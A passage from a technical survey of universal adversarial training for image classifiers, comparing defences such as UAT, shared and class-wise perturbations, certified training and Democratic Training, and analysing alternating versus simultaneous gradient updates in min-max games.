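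The theorem guarantees less when several best responses tie. At b = 0, the shifts +1.5 and −1.5 are equally harmful, and φ has a kink with slopes of about +0.24 and −0.24 on its two sides. The min-max solution is at a = 0.8, b = 0, yet neither shift gives a zero gradient there. A gradient step at +1.5 with step size 1 would move b to −0.24 and raise the worst-case loss from 0.52 to 0.58. Only an equal weighting of the two gradients gives zero, which corresponds to an adversary who plays the two shifts equally often. If each step uses the gradient at only one best response, the steps therefore have to shrink over time for the classifier to settle at the solution.

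Many neural networks use activation functions with kinks, so the gradient isn't continuous everywhere. More importantly, nobody can compute the exact best response, because the loss is not concave in the perturbation and gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. Any perturbation the program finds gives a loss no higher than φ(w), so in practice adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss.

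### One step per batch

The most faithful procedure would run the attack to completion after every change in the weights. Pérolat and colleagues had considered this too expensive, according to Shafahi and colleagues, whose Algorithm 3 avoids the expense by keeping a single perturbation throughout training and improving it a little at each batch. The program does the following for each batch:

1. It adds the current perturbation d to every image and takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss, with momentum.
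2. With the new weights, it computes the gradient g of the same batch's average loss with respect to d, and replaces d by d + ε·sign(g).
3. It projects d back to the permitted radius and keeps it for the next batch.

Step 2 moves every pixel by the full radius. If the perturbation starts at zero, each entry can only be −ε, 0 or +ε in the maximum norm, and can switch from one extreme to the other in two batches. The adversary can therefore change direction quickly when the weights change.

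The perturbation is still only an approximate best response. The gradient describes the loss near the current perturbation, but the step covers the whole radius. The gradient also comes from a single batch, 128 images in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so a direction that raises the loss on those images may raise it less on the rest. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their perturbation "mini-batch universal". The method relies on the weights changing only slightly from one batch to the next, which lets it build on earlier steps, whereas a per-instance attack would start again for each new image.

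Algorithm 3 needs two backward passes through the network per batch, compared with one for ordinary training and eight for standard per-instance training with seven PGD steps. These counts agree with the authors' estimate that the per-instance method takes about four times as much computation as UAT. A faster variant of UAT takes both gradients from one backward pass, but it produces a less robust classifier.

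Shafahi and colleagues compared signed steps on the perturbation with plain gradient steps and Adam. To judge the adversary's strength during training, they plotted accuracy just before and just after each step on the perturbation. The signed step produced the largest drop, while the plain gradient step's was too small to see. Networks trained with plain steps were also relatively vulnerable to a full attack afterwards. If the perturbation barely changes, the procedure is close to ordinary training, so the single step has to change it substantially.

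### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For the final test, Shafahi and colleagues ran their full gradient attack from scratch against each trained network. The table gives the results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 8.

| Training | Universal accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 9.2% | 95.2% |
| Per-instance, single step | 51.0% | 91.4% |
| Per-instance, PGD | 86.1% | 87.25% |
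| UAT with Adam steps | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| UAT with signed steps | 91.8% | 93.5% |

UAT's universal accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher than PGD training's, entirely because its clean accuracy was higher. The universal attack lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about 1.2 points and the UAT network's by 1.7. PGD training had already made the network resistant to universal perturbations, as the inequality between the two kinds of attack predicts. But it defended against a much stronger adversary than necessary, and the network made more mistakes on ordinary images.

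The older attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left the UAT network with 93.3% accuracy, almost the same as on clean images. The newer attack lowered accuracy to 91.8%, but this is an upper bound on the network's true accuracy against universal perturbations, because a better search might find a more harmful one.

On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues used radius 10, at which they consider per-instance training impossible. Compared with natural training, UAT lowered the clean accuracy of AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier, from 56.4% to 49.5% and raised its accuracy under the universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0%. For ResNet-101, a much deeper network, accuracy under the attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%. The paper doesn't report the robust ResNet-101's clean accuracy, so the effect of UAT on it is unknown.

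The gains are largely confined to universal perturbations. The UAT network trained with signed steps kept only 17.2% accuracy under per-instance PGD at the same radius. The network trained with Adam steps kept 2.6%, although the two were almost equally robust to universal attacks. The signed step seems to have added some per-instance robustness that the UAT objective doesn't require.

Measured robustness also depends on whether the attack is computed against the finished network. When Shafahi and colleagues made per-instance adversarial examples for a naturally trained network and reused them on the UAT network, it classified 90.0% of them correctly. Examples made for a PGD-trained network reduced its accuracy to 70.4%. Its accuracy fell to 17.2% only when they computed the attack against the finished UAT network itself.

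### One perturbation for part of a batch

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated one step at a time would stay effective as the classifier's weights changed. Their method, shared adversarial training, computes new perturbations for every batch. Since a batch is too small to yield a perturbation that works on all images, they chose an adversary stronger than a universal one but weaker than a per-instance one.

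The program divides a batch into equal groups of s images and gives each group its own perturbation. It starts from a random perturbation, runs several PGD steps on the group's average loss, and then trains the network on the perturbed images. Setting s = 1 gives ordinary per-instance adversarial training, while s = 64 with a batch of 128 gives only two perturbations. The amount of computation is the same for every s, because each PGD step requires one pass over the whole batch.

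If the adversary finds the best perturbation for each group, the worst-case losses satisfy

per-instance = groups of 1 ≥ groups of 2 ≥ groups of 4 ≥ … ≥ universal

Larger groups give a closer upper bound on the universal loss because the adversary could use any perturbation for a merged group on each of the smaller groups too, so separate groups can only help it. UAT follows a single candidate for the universal perturbation, so it can only underestimate the worst case on the data it covers. In practice, shared adversarial training may also underestimate its own bound, since a few PGD steps do not find the best perturbation for each group.

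Mummadi and colleagues also cap the adversary's loss at −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct label below 20%. They reason that the images in a group must share a single perturbation, and that an uncapped loss would reward a few confident mistakes more than many ordinary ones. A separate setting, σ, controls the balance between perturbed and clean images in the training loss.

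They measured robustness by the smallest radius at which a universal perturbation causes at least 75% error, so higher is better. For each finished network, they searched for this radius with a new attack, which took 200 steps per radius on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the trade-offs they found on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, at settings with similar clean accuracy.

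| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Radius for 75% error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, groups of 64, mild | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, groups of 64, stronger | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10, per-instance | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| ImageNet subset, natural | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet subset, groups of 32, mild | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| ImageNet subset, groups of 32, stronger | 72.7% | 25.6 |
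| ImageNet subset, per-instance | 71.8% | 23.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training of any kind, and sharing the perturbation adds a smaller amount. The measurements are noisy. With groups of 32 and equal weight on clean and perturbed images, increasing the training radius from 6 to 8 on the ImageNet subset lowered measured robustness from 17.4 to 12.7. Across dozens of settings, larger groups generally gave more robust classifiers, but small differences between individual networks mean little.

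Sharing made a larger difference in semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture. Mummadi and colleagues used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and searched for a perturbation to make the network output the same false scene for every picture. They counted the attack as a success if at least 95% of the predicted pixel labels matched the false scene.

| Training on Cityscapes | Radius for a universal attack | Radius for a per-instance attack |
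|---|---|---|
| Per-instance | 62.5 | 11 |
| Groups of 5 | 111.7 | 5.9 |

A universal perturbation of radius 19.9 fooled the undefended network. On clean pictures, both defended networks had an overlap score near 45%, compared with 49.3% for the undefended network. To match the two on clean performance, Mummadi and colleagues had to use a training radius of 8 for the per-instance adversary and 30 for the shared one. The shared adversary is weaker, so the network can train at a much larger radius for the same loss of clean performance, which probably accounts for part of the result. The last column shows that the network trained on shared perturbations was only about half as robust to per-instance attacks as the other defended network.

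Mummadi and colleagues did not run UAT, so their experiments do not show whether its single perturbation stays effective as the weights change. In Shafahi and colleagues' test, a fresh attack lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 1.7 points, which suggests that the perturbation stayed effective enough in that case.

### One perturbation for each class

The adversary can also use a separate perturbation for each class. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that a single universal perturbation harms some classes much more than others. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy for every class except "bird". Class-wise perturbations reduced accuracy to roughly 10% or less for all ten classes.

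Their training program keeps one perturbation for each label and adds it only to images with that label. It computes the gradients for the weights and all the perturbations in the same backward pass, so the method takes about as much computation as ordinary training. A real attacker couldn't choose perturbations this way, because it wouldn't know the correct labels in advance. The network therefore trains against a stronger adversary than it will face in the test.

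A class-wise adversary can choose the same perturbation for every class, and a per-instance adversary can choose the same perturbation for every image in a class. The worst-case class-wise loss therefore lies between the universal and per-instance losses. In the two-point example of the previous section, the class-wise loss equals the per-instance loss because each class has only one example. The order of moves therefore makes no difference in that example. Class-wise training solves a different game from UAT, and minimises an upper bound on the loss that UAT is meant to minimise.

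Because no code was available for UAT, Benz and colleagues wrote their own version and compared the two methods at radius 8. The results below are for wide residual networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, universal / clean | CIFAR-100, universal / clean |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 20.2 / 96.2% | 5.4 / 81.9% |
| Per-instance, PGD | 86.1 / 86.8% | 59.8 / 60.5% |
| UAT | 89.8 / 94.4% | 71.8 / 76.0% |
| Class-wise UAT | 94.8 / 94.9% | 74.0 / 77.1% |

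On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for the class-wise network and 4.6 points for the UAT network. Class-wise training helped more on ten ImageNet classes, raising universal accuracy from 81.3% to 90.4% and clean accuracy from 89.0% to 91.0%. A smaller network, ResNet-18, also became more robust on those classes, though its clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 89.2%.

The size of the improvement is uncertain for two reasons. The UAT baseline scored 89.8%, lower than the 91.8% that Shafahi and colleagues had reported for a similar network. The test attack may also have been weaker, since it left a naturally trained network with 20.2% accuracy, compared with 9.2% in the earlier work. Benz and colleagues appear to have computed a new perturbation for each finished network, but they do not say so explicitly. Their class-wise result can therefore be compared more reliably with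 their own UAT baseline, which at least faced the same kind of attack, than with the published UAT result.

### Proving a lower bound

An attack can establish only an upper bound on a network's universal accuracy. Certified training aims to produce networks for which a separate program, called a verifier, can prove a lower bound that holds whatever perturbation the adversary chooses. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduced the first such method for universal perturbations, CITRUS.

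Their method builds on interval bound propagation. The program surrounds an image with a box containing every permitted perturbed version of it, then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce from inputs in the box. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no perturbation within the box can change the label. The ranges are usually too wide because the calculation ignores many dependencies between values. A network trained to have narrow ranges over large boxes tends to lose accuracy on clean images.

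CITRUS reduces this loss by protecting each image from fewer perturbations. A perturbation that fools only one image is not much of a universal attack, so the method ignores it and concentrates on perturbations that fool at least two. For a given image, every such perturbation must also fool some other image. The program therefore proceeds as follows, with batches of five images:

1. It computes a separate adversarial perturbation for each image.
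2. It adds to each image the perturbations that it found for the other four, and leaves out the image's own.
3. It draws a small box around each of the resulting 20 points, propagates the boxes through the network, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

Xu and Singh prove that the loss over perturbations that fool at least two images is an upper bound on the universal loss, under conditions on the loss and on how many images the worst perturbation fools. Because the boxes in step 3 only approximate this set of perturbations, the guarantee comes from the verifier rather than the training loss. The verifier checks the trained network without running any attack.

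The verifier takes the test images in groups of five and bounds how many in each group one perturbation could make the network misclassify. An adversary with a different perturbation for each group can cause at least as many errors as one with a single perturbation for all images, so the average over groups is a valid lower bound for the whole test set. A similar argument underlies the groups that Mummadi and colleagues use in training.

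| Training, CIFAR-10, radius 8 | Certified universal accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-instance, PGD | 0.0% | 87.3% |
| UAT | 0.87% | 94.3% |
| Class-wise UAT | 1.51% | 94.9% |
| SABR (certified, per-instance) | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| CITRUS | 39.9% | 63.1% |

The 0.87% for UAT means that the verifier could prove robustness for almost none of the images, not that some perturbation fools the network on 99% of them. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, the UAT network with the same clean accuracy, 94.3%, kept 91.6% under attack. If both results apply to the same kind of network, its true universal accuracy could lie anywhere between 0.87% and 91.6%. The attack result may well be closer to the truth, since the verifier is conservative by design and works badly on networks that weren't trained to have narrow ranges.

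Compared with SABR, an earlier certified method that protects each image from its own worst perturbation, CITRUS gained almost 11 points of clean accuracy and lost less than 2 points of certified accuracy. When Xu and Singh put each image's own perturbation back into the training loss, clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2% and certified accuracy hardly changed (39.9% to 40.1%), which supports their explanation. At the smaller radius of 2, CITRUS reached 83.5% clean and 67.0% certified accuracy, slightly better on both measures than the per-instance methods in their comparison.

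Certified training still loses a lot of accuracy on unchanged images. At radius 8, CITRUS misclassifies more than a third of them, whereas UAT misclassifies about 6%. A developer who needs a proof of robustness may accept this loss. For other developers, the comparison depends on how much they trust the attacks used to measure UAT's high accuracy.

### Recent defences

Democratic Training, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, repairs an already trained network without computing a universal perturbation. They had noticed that universal perturbations lower the entropy of a network's deep layers, meaning that a few neurons dominate the activity. The method takes clean images, at most 5% of the training set, and perturbs each one separately to lower this entropy. It then trains the network to label both the clean and the perturbed images correctly.

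The adversary in this procedure minimises entropy while the classifier minimises its classification loss, so the game isn't zero-sum. Danskin's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a step on the weights to lower the worst-case universal loss, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

Most of those experiments concern targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the network assign one chosen label to every image. Across seven networks, the average success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Sun and colleagues had computed these perturbations for the original networks, however, before the repair. In an appendix they computed new perturbations against six of the repaired networks:

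| Average over six repaired networks | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations made for the original networks | 2.6% | 66.5% |
| Perturbations made for the repaired networks | 23.6% | 48.6% |

The fresh attack succeeded about nine times as often, with success rates on individual networks ranging from 5.8% to 40.9%. The repair still helps, but the 2.8% figure is not comparable with the results for UAT or shared adversarial training, because those come from attacks on the finished networks.

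Sun and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to avoid lowering the entropy, and found success rates below 1% on a repaired ResNet-50. But when they switched the entropy term off, the success rate was still only 0.1%, although the ordinary attack succeeded on 11.5% of images when they computed it against the repaired network. They therefore seem to have computed the entropy-aware perturbations against the original network too. The experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew the method and had the repaired weights.

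The success rate of untargeted attacks, which only need to change the label, fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, apparently again with perturbations made for the original networks. Sun and colleagues suggest that the defence works less well here because untargeted perturbations do not lower the entropy as clearly.

The Democratic Training paper cites UAT but does not include it as a baseline. In one of the paper's experiments, networks were trained further on ten precomputed universal perturbations, and the targeted attack still succeeded 22.3% of the time on average. The paper's other comparisons with adversarial training use per-instance methods. One of these, TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against per-instance robustness, reached 81.6% accuracy under the universal attack, higher than Democratic Training's average of 69.3%, but lost 11 points of clean accuracy. It is still unknown whether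 Democratic Training would do better than UAT with equal data and a fresh attack.

For vision-language models, which process images and text together, much current interest is in defences that avoid retraining. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, divides defences into those that change the training process, those that adjust the model while it is in use, and those that leave the model unchanged and alter its inputs or internal features. Adversarial fine-tuning belongs to the first group, and Fu describes it as effective but computationally demanding and not always able to protect against new kinds of attack. *T-VSS* (2026) likewise argues that adversarial training is too demanding for large models, because it requires labelled data, repeated computation of adversarial examples and compute-intensive retraining. The paper proposes a defence that works at inference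 time.

UAT would avoid some of that computation because it updates one perturbation instead of attacking each example separately. It would still need labelled data and backward passes through the whole model.

Defences that only process the input have had limited success against universal attacks. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that its universal attack withstands random changes to the image, JPEG compression and restoration with a diffusion model better than earlier attacks do. *LAMP* reports a 70.2% success rate against a defence designed for attackers who cannot see the model's weights. These tests cover defences other than UAT, so they don't show how well a vision-language model trained by UAT would resist the same attacks. Sun and colleagues leave language models and transformers, the architecture behind most vision-language models, to future work.

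## Alternating and simultaneous gradient updates

Shafahi and colleagues tested both update orders. Algorithm 3, described in the previous section, alternates and needs two backward passes per batch. Algorithm 4 updates simultaneously and needs only one, because it computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation together, at the old weights. It then takes the same steps as Algorithm 3. The min-max objective is also the same, so the classifier still moves first in the game. However, the perturbation applied to the next batch is based on weights that are one step out of date.

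Shafahi and colleagues expected the order of updates to matter little because universal perturbations are approximately "image-agnostic". That property explains why a perturbation improved on one batch still works on the next, which both algorithms require, but not why a perturbation computed for the old weights should suit the new ones. Whether it does depends on how far the weights move in one step and how sensitive the worst perturbation is to that change.

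| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Universal accuracy | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, alternating | 93.5% | 91.8% | 1.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, simultaneous | 93.5% | 86.1% | 7.4 points |
| ImageNet AlexNet, alternating | 49.5% | 42.0% | 7.5 points |
| ImageNet AlexNet, simultaneous | 48.4% | 28.3% | 20.1 points |

On CIFAR-10, the attack did more than four times as much damage to the network trained with simultaneous updates as to the one trained with alternating updates, though Shafahi and colleagues describe the loss of robustness as slight. On AlexNet, it did nearly three times as much. But Algorithm 4 halves the training time, to about that of ordinary training, and it still compares well with per-instance training. The network trained against PGD had the same universal accuracy, 86.1%, but its clean accuracy was 6 points lower and its training needed about eight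 times as many backward passes.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of update order, because Algorithm 4 uses half as much computation and the paper doesn't test whether training it for twice as long would close the gap. The paper also doesn't report whether each algorithm was tuned separately. A learning rate that suits alternating updates may be too high for simultaneous ones, because with larger steps the old weights approximate the new ones less well.

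The paper also gives a single figure for each network, without error bars or repeated training runs. It repeats only its experiment on the cap on the attack's loss, using five random subsets of the training data. The effect is in the same direction on both datasets, and a difference of almost 14 points on ImageNet is probably not due to chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Simultaneous updates don't always give poor results. The class-wise method of Benz and colleagues also computes all its gradients in one pass, and it reached 94.8% universal accuracy on CIFAR-10, though possibly under a weaker attack.

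### A game where only the update order matters

A small game shows how the same objective can behave differently under alternating and simultaneous updates. The classifier chooses a number x to minimise the payoff f(x, y) = xy, and the adversary chooses y to maximise it. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, x = y = 0 is a Nash equilibrium, and the min-max and max-min values are both 0, so the order in which the players commit makes no difference.

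The gradient of xy is y with respect to x, and x with respect to y. Ignoring the limits on x and y for the moment, simultaneous updates with step size s give

x′ = x − sy  and  y′ = y + sx

Squaring and adding the two equations cancels the cross terms:

x′² + y′² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²)

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + s²). At s = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps and about 145 in 1,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

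Alternating updates use the new x in the second equation:

x′ = x − sy  and  y′ = y + sx′

This small change conserves the quantity x² + y² − sxy. To check, note that y′ − sx′ = y, so

x′² + y′² − sx′y′ = x′² + y′y = x′² + y² + sx′y = x′(x′ + sy) + y² = x′x + y² = x² + y² − sxy

For any step size below 2, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium. The players keep moving around this ellipse, so they neither diverge nor converge to the equilibrium. At s = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, with its farthest point only about 5% farther from the equilibrium than its nearest.

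The average of the alternating choices converges. Each step changes x by −sy, so after T steps the average value of y is (x₀ − x_T)/(sT), where x₀ and x_T are the first and last values of x. Since x stays bounded, the average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The formula also holds for simultaneous updates, but x_T oscillates with growing amplitude, so the average doesn't converge.

Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, go one step further than alternation. In the simplest version of their method, the adversary computes its gradient at a point beyond the new x, namely x + γ(x′ − x) with γ > 1. Setting γ = 0 gives simultaneous updates and γ = 1 gives alternating ones. In the game xy, one step multiplies areas in the plane by

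1 − (γ − 1)s²

This factor is 1 + s² for simultaneous updates, 1 for alternating updates, and less than 1 for γ > 1. When γ > 1 and the step size is small enough, the players spiral in to the equilibrium. This method needs no more gradients per step than simultaneous or alternating updates.

Universal training differs from this example in that the perturbation is bounded and moves by the full radius at each step. A closer analogue limits y to between −1 and 1 and replaces the adversary's step by y + sign(x), projected back to that range. The worst-case payoff for a given x is then |x|. Starting from x = s/2 and y = 1, the two rules produce these values of x, in multiples of s:

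| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Simultaneous | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Neither rule diverges, but with simultaneous updates the adversary responds to a change in the sign of x one step late. The classifier overshoots in the meantime, and its worst-case payoff reaches 1.5s instead of 0.5s. Something similar may contribute to the gap between Algorithms 3 and 4, but it can't easily explain the whole gap, because the overshoot is proportional to the classifier's step size, and Shafahi and colleagues' learning rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.1 to 0.001 during training.

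### Convergence theory and its assumptions

Lee and colleagues prove that alternating updates converge faster than simultaneous ones when the payoff is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. Such a payoff curves upward in x and downward in y by at least some fixed amount everywhere. The proof also requires that the gradients change at a limited rate. Under these conditions, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and both update rules reach it if the step sizes are suitable.

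The number of steps depends on three condition numbers. κ_x and κ_y compare the largest and smallest curvature in each player's own variable, and κ_xy measures how strongly the players' choices interact relative to that curvature. Apart from constants and a factor for the desired accuracy, the numbers of steps are

simultaneous: κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy²

alternating: at most κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy(√κ_x + √κ_y)

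If all three condition numbers are 100, the first expression is 10,200 and the second is 2,200. The first can't be improved, because some games of this kind need that many steps. Alternation's advantage comes from the interaction between the players, so the two rules perform about equally well when that interaction is weak.

Alternating updates had a larger advantage in experiments on random games with 100 variables per player. Averaged over 30 runs, simultaneous updates needed 1,974 gradient computations in one setting, while alternating updates needed 106. In the hardest setting, the averages were about 417,000 for simultaneous updates and 777 for alternating updates.

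Lee and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They scored the generated images by their distance from real images, so lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, the mean score was 45.0 (standard deviation 1.2) with simultaneous updates and 24.2 (standard deviation 1.7) with alternating updates. On pictures of bedrooms, the means were 131.2 with simultaneous updates and 9.0 with alternating updates. Because these results come from repeated runs, they are better evidence that update order can matter for deep networks than Shafahi and colleagues' single figures. But both players in these experiments are networks with many weights, whereas the adversary in universal training controls one bounded vector.

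A second line of theory covers bilinear games, in which the payoff is linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed. The simplest example is the game xy. Matrix games, in which each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of actions, are also bilinear. Universal training would become a matrix game if the classifier could only draw from a fixed list of networks and the adversary from a fixed list of perturbations.

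Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, measured the total amount the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies over T steps. The literature also calls this total a duality gap, although the min-max and max-min values of a matrix game are equal. With alternating updates, the total falls at a rate of O(1/T). The proof requires either an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability or a starting point close to an equilibrium.

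Numerical worst-case calculations suggested a rate of only O(1/√T) for simultaneous updates. In experiments on random matrix games with a fixed step size of 0.01, alternating updates followed the 1/T rate over a million steps, while simultaneous updates failed to converge.

The proof uses a quantity of the same form as x² + y² − sxy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players' strategies at first hit the limits on their probabilities, and the quantity falls each time they do. Later the strategies circle inside the limits and the quantity stays constant, as in the unbounded game.

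*AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (Nan, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) removed both conditions. Its computer-checked proof covers every finite matrix game and every starting point. After T steps with step size η, the total gain from deviating is at most 15/(2ηT). But the permitted step size can be very small, because it depends on the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any action it uses, and on how much worse the unused actions are. If the constant determined by these two quantities is 0.01 and the payoff matrix has norm 1, the theorem needs over 200,000 steps to guarantee a gain below 0.01.

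Alternation also helps several other learning rules:

- Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, prove a rate of O(log T/T) for a family that includes multiplicative weights, in which players raise the probability of successful actions by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.
- Tao and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games*, modify multiplicative weights to exploit the alternation and reach O(log d/T) in games with d actions per player.
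- *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) gives a game with four actions in which one learning rule converges to the equilibrium with alternating updates and stays away from it with simultaneous ones.

One exception is fictitious play. Nan and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Lazarsfeld and colleagues that it can be as slow as 1/√T even when the players alternate.

Most of these guarantees concern average strategies. Nan and colleagues (2026) give a two-by-two game in which the players' latest strategies stay a fixed distance from equilibrium for any step size. Developers of neural networks normally keep the final weights. Averaging the weights from different stages of training wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the loss isn't convex in the weights, so the averaged network can have a higher loss than the average of the losses at those stages.

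Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, study games closer to neural network training, in which each player controls the weights of its own network. The payoff is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, but not convex or concave in the weights, a structure they call "hidden" convex-concave. They prove that alternating updates converge quickly to a saddle point with high probability if both networks are wide enough and start from suitable random weights. They chose alternating updates partly because simultaneous updates at equal speeds can diverge in such games.

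The theorem applies to smooth networks with one hidden layer, whose width must grow roughly as n³/m for n training examples with m input values each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, this would be about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constant factors. The authors acknowledge that practical networks are typically much deeper. Universal training also differs in structure, because the adversary has no network of its own and its perturbation is part of the classifier's input.

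Deep classifiers meet none of these convexity assumptions, and the standard analysis relies on the size of the gradient, which the signed step in Algorithms 3 and 4 ignores. The theory gives a plausible reason why alternation helped Shafahi and colleagues, but it doesn't predict how much alternation helps or guarantee that either algorithm converges.

### Local minimax points

Without convexity, finding a global solution is computationally intractable in general, so the realistic question is where gradient steps can settle. Jin and colleagues proposed the local minimax point as a local version of a solution to the classifier-first game. A pair (w*, d*) is a local minimax point if, for every small enough δ, all weights w and perturbations d within δ of w* and d* satisfy

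L(w*, d) ≤ L(w*, d*) ≤ max L(w, d′) over all d′ with ‖d′ − d*‖ ≤ h(δ)

where h(δ) is some distance that shrinks to zero with δ. The left-hand inequality means that the adversary can't gain by a small change. The right-hand inequality means that the classifier can't gain by one either, once the adversary has made a small adjustment in response. A local Nash equilibrium is more demanding. It requires the classifier to have no profitable small change even if the adversary stays at d*.

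For the payoff −x² + 5xy − y², the origin is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. If y stayed at 0, the classifier could lower the payoff by moving x away from 0, which rules out a Nash equilibrium. But the adversary's best response to x is y = 5x/2, which raises the payoff to 21x²/4, so a classifier that expects this response does best to stay at x = 0.

Whether gradient steps settle there depends on the players' relative speeds. Let the adversary's step size be γ times the classifier's. For very small steps, the players' paths follow

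dx/dt = (2x − 5y)/γ  and  dy/dt = 5x − 2y

Small deviations from the origin die out if the sum of the two diagonal coefficients, 2/γ − 2, is negative and the determinant, 21/γ, is positive. The determinant is always positive, so the origin is stable exactly when γ > 1, that is, when the adversary is faster than the classifier.

Reversing the signs gives the payoff x² − 5xy + y² and the opposite result. The origin is now stable only when γ < 1, even though it minimizes the payoff in y and the adversary could gain at once by moving. The adversary stays there because the faster classifier would respond with x = 5y/2 and reduce the payoff to −21y²/4. The origin is therefore a local solution of the adversary-first game.

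In these two examples, the slower player acts like the one who commits first. The order in which the program updates the variables matters much less. As the step sizes shrink, simultaneous and alternating updates follow the same path, and in the game xy the growth factor √(1 + s²) is approximately 1 + s²/2. The players' relative speeds still matter in that limit.

Jin and colleagues prove a general version for a very fast adversary. As γ goes to infinity, the stable points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases in which the payoff has no curvature in some direction of the adversary's variable. A fast adversary can nearly finish responding before the classifier moves much, so the classifier in effect descends on the locally worst loss. At any fixed γ, the method may be unstable at a local minimax point, or it may settle at a point that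 is a local solution of neither sequential game. Strict local Nash equilibria, however, are stable at every γ.

The degenerate cases are a serious exception. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022) find in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that gradient methods often fail to converge to degenerate local minimax points. They also show that even two more stable variants of gradient descent-ascent need different step sizes for the two players to converge to local minimax points in general, and that one of the step sizes can't be arbitrarily small.

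Universal adversarial training uses a fast adversary, since its signed steps are large and the weights change only slightly between batches. This may help explain why plain gradient steps on the perturbation gave less robust networks. The theorem applies only by analogy, because it concerns ordinary gradients with very small steps.

### When a fast adversary isn't enough

Making the adversary faster only helps it reach a nearby maximum, which can be far from the worst case, as the two-point example with logistic loss shows. At radius 1.5, the classifier-first solution for the score ax + b is a = 0.8 and b = 0, with a worst-case loss of 0.52, but gradient steps can't stay there because the gradient is nonzero at both of the worst shifts, +1.5 and −1.5. Jin and colleagues note that, in general, a global min-max solution need not be a local minimax point, or even a point where the gradients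 are zero.

Suppose training starts at this solution with the perturbation at +1.5, and a and b must stay between −2 and 2. The classifier lowers b to adapt to the shift. As long as b > −1.5a, the loss at +1.5 still rises outward, so the adversary's gradient steps keep the perturbation there. With small steps on the weights, this condition holds throughout, and training settles at about a = 1.95 and b = −2. The loss is then 0.18 under the stored perturbation but about 1.5 under the shift −1.5, nearly three times the min-max value.

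This end point is a local Nash equilibrium and therefore a local minimax point. Using a faster adversary, alternating updates or signed steps would not move training away from it, because the gradient at +1.5 keeps pointing outward. The classifier has learned to cancel one shift, as it would if the adversary had committed first. A new attack that starts from zero would find the shift −1.5 immediately.

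Restarting the perturbation from random points during training, as Mummadi and colleagues do for every batch, makes this kind of failure less likely. In Shafahi and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 result, an attack computed from scratch did little damage, so there is no sign of a failure as large as the one in the example.

Jin and colleagues also analyse an adversary that avoids the problem. Before each small step on the weights, it finds a response within a fixed error of the global best one. The classifier then approaches points where the worst-case loss is nearly stationary, up to an error that grows with the adversary's error. No known method guarantees such responses for a deep network. The result also depends on the classifier taking small gradient steps instead of jumping to its own best response.

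## Why training by repeated best responses can cycle

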